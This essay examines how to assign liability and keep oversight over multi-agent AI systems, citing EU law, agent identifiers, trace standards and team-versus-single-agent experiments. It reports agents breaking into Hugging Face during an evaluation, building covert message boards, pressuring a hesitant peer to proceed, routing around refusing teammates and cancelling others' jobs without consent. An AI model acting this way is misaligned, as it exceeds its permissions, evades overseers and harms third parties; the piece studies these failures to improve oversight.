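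The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a simpler approach for people who suffer harm. Under it, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a supplier's computers, and covers defects caused by updates under the manufacturer's control.

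The customer with the damaged kitchen could sue the shop, which sold the kettle under its own name and therefore counts as its manufacturer. If the speech software was a defective component, the customer could also sue the speech company. When several companies are liable for the same damage, any of them may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the others. The customer only has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the fire, not which of the agent's thousand steps was decisive.

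Courts can further ease the customer's burden of proof. They can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or causal link that the customer has shown to be likely, which the company must then disprove. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it, so the rules cover at least some failures caused by interactions between products.

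Attribution remains difficult, but the problem moves from the customer to the companies, which have the records and can settle it in their contracts. A component maker can still escape liability by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is still liable for that product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that, for open-source AI, policymakers consider how developers release a system when deciding who should deal with its harms.

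The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer whose card the shop charged twice would have to rely on other law. It also doesn't cover discrimination by itself, which is the main worry about software that ranks job applicants. Only people can claim under it, not companies. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other lawsuits about AI.

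In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. This would put liability closer to the start of the chain. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

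Under the EU directive, an injured person can start with the company whose name is on the product. The American draft points to the model's developer, who is often easier to find, better able to pay, and has the most influence over what the model tends to do. But the developer may know nothing about the kettle or the permissions the shop gave the agent. If a pipeline used three developers' models, a court would also have to decide whose model had acted, and even the best attribution methods still make many mistakes on that question.

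### A failure with one company behind it

Responsibility is much easier to trace when one company runs everything, as an incident in July 2026 shows. While OpenAI was evaluating its agents on cybersecurity tasks, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

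So many agents took part that it would be very hard to say which one made the decisive error. California's case doesn't depend on identifying that agent. OpenAI developed the agents and ran the evaluation, so the state could direct its complaint at the company's safeguards as a whole. The complaint is only an allegation, and a court may reject it. OpenAI can argue about what it should have foreseen, but it can't say that another supplier was in charge of the agents.

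If the model, the software that coordinated the agents, the evaluation, and the computers had instead come from four different companies, the model company could have argued that the evaluation encouraged break-ins. The evaluation company could have argued that the agents were supposed to be isolated, and the company running the computers that nobody had told it what they were for. Each might have been right about its own contract. METR would have needed records from all four companies, possibly with timestamps from different clocks and different names for the same agent.

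More suppliers might also have made the attack less likely. A separate company running the computers would have had its own reasons to watch for strange traffic and block it, and an outside evaluator might have refused to start until somebody had tested the isolation. So dividing control can add people who can stop a failure while making it harder to decide who should have stopped it. A contract that makes one company answerable for the whole evaluation would keep most of the added protection, provided that company could inspect the others' work and halt the agents.

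### Agent identifiers and shared traces

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that links to information about who runs the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot. They point out that without identifiers, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and anyone who wants to shut down a malfunctioning system may not know whom to contact.

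Identifiers would help most when a stranger's agent makes an honest mistake. If an agent mistakenly ordered 4,000 kettles from the shop, the shop could look up its operator and ask for confirmation before sending them. A criminal would leave the identifier out or steal one, so the shop would also need to refuse orders from agents without a valid identifier, much as a website can refuse visitors who don't log in. An agent that breaks out of a test is also unlikely to attach its identifier to what it does next.

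Some systems create agents as they work. The helpers in Anthropic's Research feature, for example, last only as long as one question, so each helper's identifier would have to point to the lead agent and, through it, to the customer and the company. Even then, the identifier would show whose agent acted but not whose mistake it was, and the agent that told the kettle to boil for eighty minutes would have a valid one. To be useful for accountability, the entry behind the identifier should name an organisation that has agreed to answer for the agent, which registers of software owners often failed to do.

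A shared trace format would let investigators combine records from several suppliers. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard from ordinary software, defines common fields for recording which program called which, when, and whether the call succeeded. OpenInference adds fields for AI applications. Both work well for following a request from one company's system to the next, but the records they produce by default may contain little information about why an agent did something.

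Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this in *TelemetrySuffBench* with 312 artificial traces, 216 of which contained a fault. In each faulty run, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, as if an agent had picked the wrong customer's order number. Every later component processed that record correctly, and a final check detected the mistake. Zhu and Pu asked five language models to determine whether a fault had occurred and where it began.

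With the full trace, the models correctly identified the step where the failure started between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that have direct equivalents in the two standards, the models still detected nearly every failure but found that step at most 0.5% of the time. They also failed completely when the researchers removed only the record of what the component had chosen. All the faults were of one type, and companies can add their own fields to the standards, so the models may do better on real traces. But a company that records only the basic fields of a shared format should expect to learn that something went wrong, but very little about who caused it.

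Suppliers are also least willing to share the missing fields. A record of what an agent decided and what information it relied on may reveal a company's instructions to its agent or a customer's private messages. Suppliers could keep these details themselves under a common identifier and release them after an accident, and European courts' power to order disclosure gives them a reason to keep good records. The contract would have to require this in advance, because a supplier that deletes its logs after a month can't provide them to a later investigation.

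Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of traces that looked identical but had faults in different places, so the only correct response was to decline to name a faulty component. Telling the models to answer only when the evidence pointed to one origin reduced unjustified answers from three of them by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. The other two still named a component in every case.

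## Is one general agent easier to oversee than many services?

A company could avoid searching for the faulty supplier by giving the whole job to one agent. The kettle shop might have a single general agent answer complaints, pay refunds, book couriers and set prices, all on one developer's model. If a customer paid twice, the shop would have one agent to examine and one developer to call. But that agent would have the card password, the customer records and the price list, so one mistaken conclusion could affect all three.

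The problems with services favor a single general agent only if that agent avoids them. Researchers have begun to give the same work to one agent and to several, which provides much better evidence than comparing one company's microservices with another company's chatbot. Most of these experiments use a general model in every role, so they test the effect of dividing work among general agents, and narrow services might behave differently.

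### Does the team finish the task?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together. In the second, a lead agent directed the rest. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, gave every arrangement the same tools and total computing budget, and measured how many tasks each completed correctly.

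Whether a team did better than a single agent depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a lead agent 63.1%, because separate agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at once. In a planning game where players craft objects, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the best kind of team only 34.6%. Crafting an object took a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams wasted effort assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Adding agents usually made results worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though six sets of tasks are weak evidence for an exact threshold.

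These results measure task success, not ease of oversight. The number of turns is more relevant to an overseer. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a team with a lead took 27.7, so a person checking the team would have almost four times as many turns to read, for nearly the same overall success rate (46.3% against 46.6%). Some of the extra turns were useful checks. Teams with a lead left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, against a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%.

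Kim and colleagues report that agents working alone in parallel "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause and don't measure unsafe acts. The parallel agents failed 63% of tasks, only modestly more than the 53% a single agent failed.

The models date from 2025, and most of the teams had no more than four agents. Giving a team and a single agent the same token budget is a fair way to isolate the effect of teamwork, but products don't usually work that way. Anthropic, for example, lets a team of agents use far more tokens than one agent would.

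### What a team leaves unchecked

A team of agents may do a job well and still break rules that a member working alone would have kept. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of them, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose problems resembled real cases that American regulators had pursued. Other models scored the proposals for business value and for compliance with Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how its models should behave.

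Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than a single agent on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from refusals, because a single agent that refused ended the job, while a team stopped emailing the members who refused and carried on. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model would show this gap.

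Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to find out why it happens and what closes it. In their clearest test, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. With 100 patients, of whom the program treats *t*, the average cost is

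500 + 35*t* dollars

The test group contained 28 sepsis cases. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, at an average of $1,445. The budget allows for 14, so even a perfect program that kept to it would miss half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between missing the 95% target and exceeding the budget.

Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message each other. Every member of a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models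 had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tests one agent, or even one team on one task, therefore can't predict how a team will do on another task.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Using a model to read the agents' transcripts, they found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Those three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the difference between team and single agent in the sepsis task. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this suggests but doesn't prove that they caused the difference. In the news task they account for only 16%, which could be chance.

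The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the plain team, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

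The safety lead was one of the eight coders, assigned to make the whole system safe and allowed to change any file. Naming a safety lead worked about as well as using a single agent for sepsis but did almost nothing for the news recommender, where only the combination came close to the single agent. Having coders review each other's code didn't reliably help. Telling every coder to feel personally responsible was also unreliable, as one would expect from Thompson's account of many hands. Making coders report their worries to the project manager didn't reliably help either, and the manager could read the code but had no tools to edit it.

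These experiments had no human overseer. They measure what the agents produced, which shows how much an overseer would have had to catch. They cover only Anthropic's models, on jobs small enough for one agent to keep track of, and they use the single agent as the standard of good behaviour without showing that it is safe. A narrower service might do better in one respect, since a program that only reads patient records can't make excuses for a bad result, but it also couldn't notice that the finished system was discharging people with sepsis. Making the parts narrower therefore increases the need for a person or component that can see how the whole system behaves.

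### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams at least wanted the same thing. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different person, and the people competed for something scarce. The researchers compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models, and mostly measured how good the result was for the group. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could send each other messages:

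| What people shared | Measure | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with the facts in one call | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% |
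| A clinic's calendar, with the facts spread over several calls | The same | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips, the coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams often stalled. As the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. More communication did not reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents without a message channel succeeded more often than those with one (81.0% versus 69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

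Some of the better scores came from behaviour that an overseer would want to stop. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that chose its design by the value of finished work could end up rewarding agents for cancelling each other's jobs.

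The coordinator has an advantage because it sees everyone's requests, not because it is a better agent. This makes it useful to the group, but its mistakes also affect everyone. Paliskara and colleagues did not test what happens when a coordinator favours one user or when someone tricks it into revealing another patient's illness.

### Seeing and correcting the work

A general agent's developer can often read the reasoning it writes down as it works, and every use of a tool can leave a record. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found passages in which its agents had reasoned that their actions were probably unauthorised, but it found much of this by searching afterwards. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting such behaviour. An agent's written reasoning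 may also omit some of the influences on its decisions.

Services give an overseer fixed points to inspect. When the complaints service requests £40 from the payment service, a person or program can check that request, and Drexler hoped independent critics would do so. But these handovers also lose information, because one agent has to compress its context into a message for the next. An overseer therefore has a choice between one long, complete record and several short ones that are easier to check but may omit the reason for a decision.

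The clearest advantage of separate services is that they are easier to correct, at least when they don't share a base model. The shop can replace a faulty translation service without changing how it handles refunds. A developer who retrains a general agent to be stricter about refunds may also change how it writes to customers or sets prices, and would have to test all of that again.

After the Hugging Face incident, Daniel Alabi, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that an agent can gain abilities as it works, and that each gain should prompt a new decision about its tools and about whether the task should continue. This matters most in long jobs. In a divided system, that decision can naturally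 be made when one service requests access to another. For a general agent, somebody has to create such decision points, for example by making it request each new permission.

### Does stopping one part stop the activity?

The shop could switch off a complaints service and go on selling kettles, but that might not end a wave of wrongful refunds. Stopping a service ends a harmful activity only if every route to the harm passes through that service. Stopping one of five agents that can each request a refund achieves very little, because the other four can still request them. If only the payment service can reach the card company, however, stopping it ends all refunds, whatever the other agents decide.

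Agents can also find new routes when one is blocked. In the experiments by Shen et al., the consulting agents worked around colleagues who refused. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it judged an action unauthorised, and another posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

That incident is the best-documented attempt to stop many agents by acting on one component they shared. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and, in many cases, no way to communicate. The agents turned a service that stores software packages into a message board, and by early July their activity had taken the service down. OpenAI's security team closed a security hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board as a side effect. Evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had made another board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

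OpenAI had the power to stop everything because it ran all the agents, but the people who could have used that power did not know everything that was happening. One internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI started ending the evaluation runs only after another alert on 19 July. It then quarantined the model behind most of the activity, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

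The shared model was useful here, though elsewhere it is a source of shared mistakes. OpenAI could lock away one set of weights and so keep thousands of future agents from starting. No single developer could do this if the agents were built on several developers' models or on a model that anyone can download.

A single off switch is also blunt. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos, its strongest models at the time, or face sweeping export controls. Amazon's chief executive had told officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) recounts that the government imposed the controls that night and Anthropic took both models offline. The shutdown was fast and complete, but it took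 the models away from everyone, whatever they used them for. Uber, by contrast, can shut down thousands of less important services and keep its cars running.

Restarting the models took much longer than stopping them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes weeks of talks, in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour under stress with government specialists. Because the models were general, the government had to satisfy itself about the whole system. If the weakness had been in one separable service, the two sides might have argued only about that service.

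### Who answers for one agent?

Responsibility is easier to trace when one company runs everything, as OpenAI did, but that company may not know it is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, about a day after somebody looked in the right place, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. It said so publicly on 21 July.

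This simplicity also makes outsiders depend on one company for nearly all the evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They covered events up to 13 July, which left out the agents' last week of activity. They state that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for deeper inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. It thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI declined to supply the training records, no other company could.

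### Designs between the two

A company can use one general agent instead of fifty small ones without making it all-powerful. Google's modular program kept firm boundaries in the code without running every part separately, and an AI system can similarly separate thinking from permissions. At the kettle shop, one general agent could handle each complaint from the first email to the refund, so no information would be lost in a handover. Ordinary programs outside the agent would hold the passwords and enforce limits on what it could do.

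If the payment program caps each refund at £50 but not the number of refunds, an agent that misreads the returns policy can still pay out £50,000 in a thousand small mistakes. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss, and a person could raise it during a real product recall. Limits like these won't catch an agent that is rude or wrong without overspending.

A second possibility is a few broad services. The shop might have one agent that talks to customers and can't pay anyone, another that pays refunds and never reads a customer's email, and a third that deals with couriers. With only three services, the shop could plausibly test every pair. If an email tricks the first agent, that agent can't pay out money. It can still send the second agent a persuasive request, so the second agent needs its own access to the order records.

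The experiments give some support to parts of these designs, but nobody has yet tested either design as a whole against its alternatives for ease of oversight. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the teams sharing a computing budget, teams of every size did better. When told to rank jobs by value, they beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. For the code queue, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's priorities worked about as well as giving them a lead. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This is evidence that clear rules can repair a team, but it doesn't show that teams are better, because the coordinator didn't have those instructions.

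Adding a lead can also make little difference, and a simple software check can help more. In the shared food orders and trips, the typical failure was that an agent checked out before reading the others' messages. The researchers reran the failed Opus 5 cases under different rules. With the original rules, 45.5% succeeded the second time. When only a lead could check out, 47.4% succeeded, which was no real improvement, because the lead could be just as hasty. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

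The kettle shop would still need a person above any AI safety lead it appoints. If the lead runs on the same model as its team, it may share the team's blind spots, and it can't be held accountable by a customer or a court. The person needs an alarm that combines warnings from every service, and the authority to freeze payments without persuading the team whose agent is making them.
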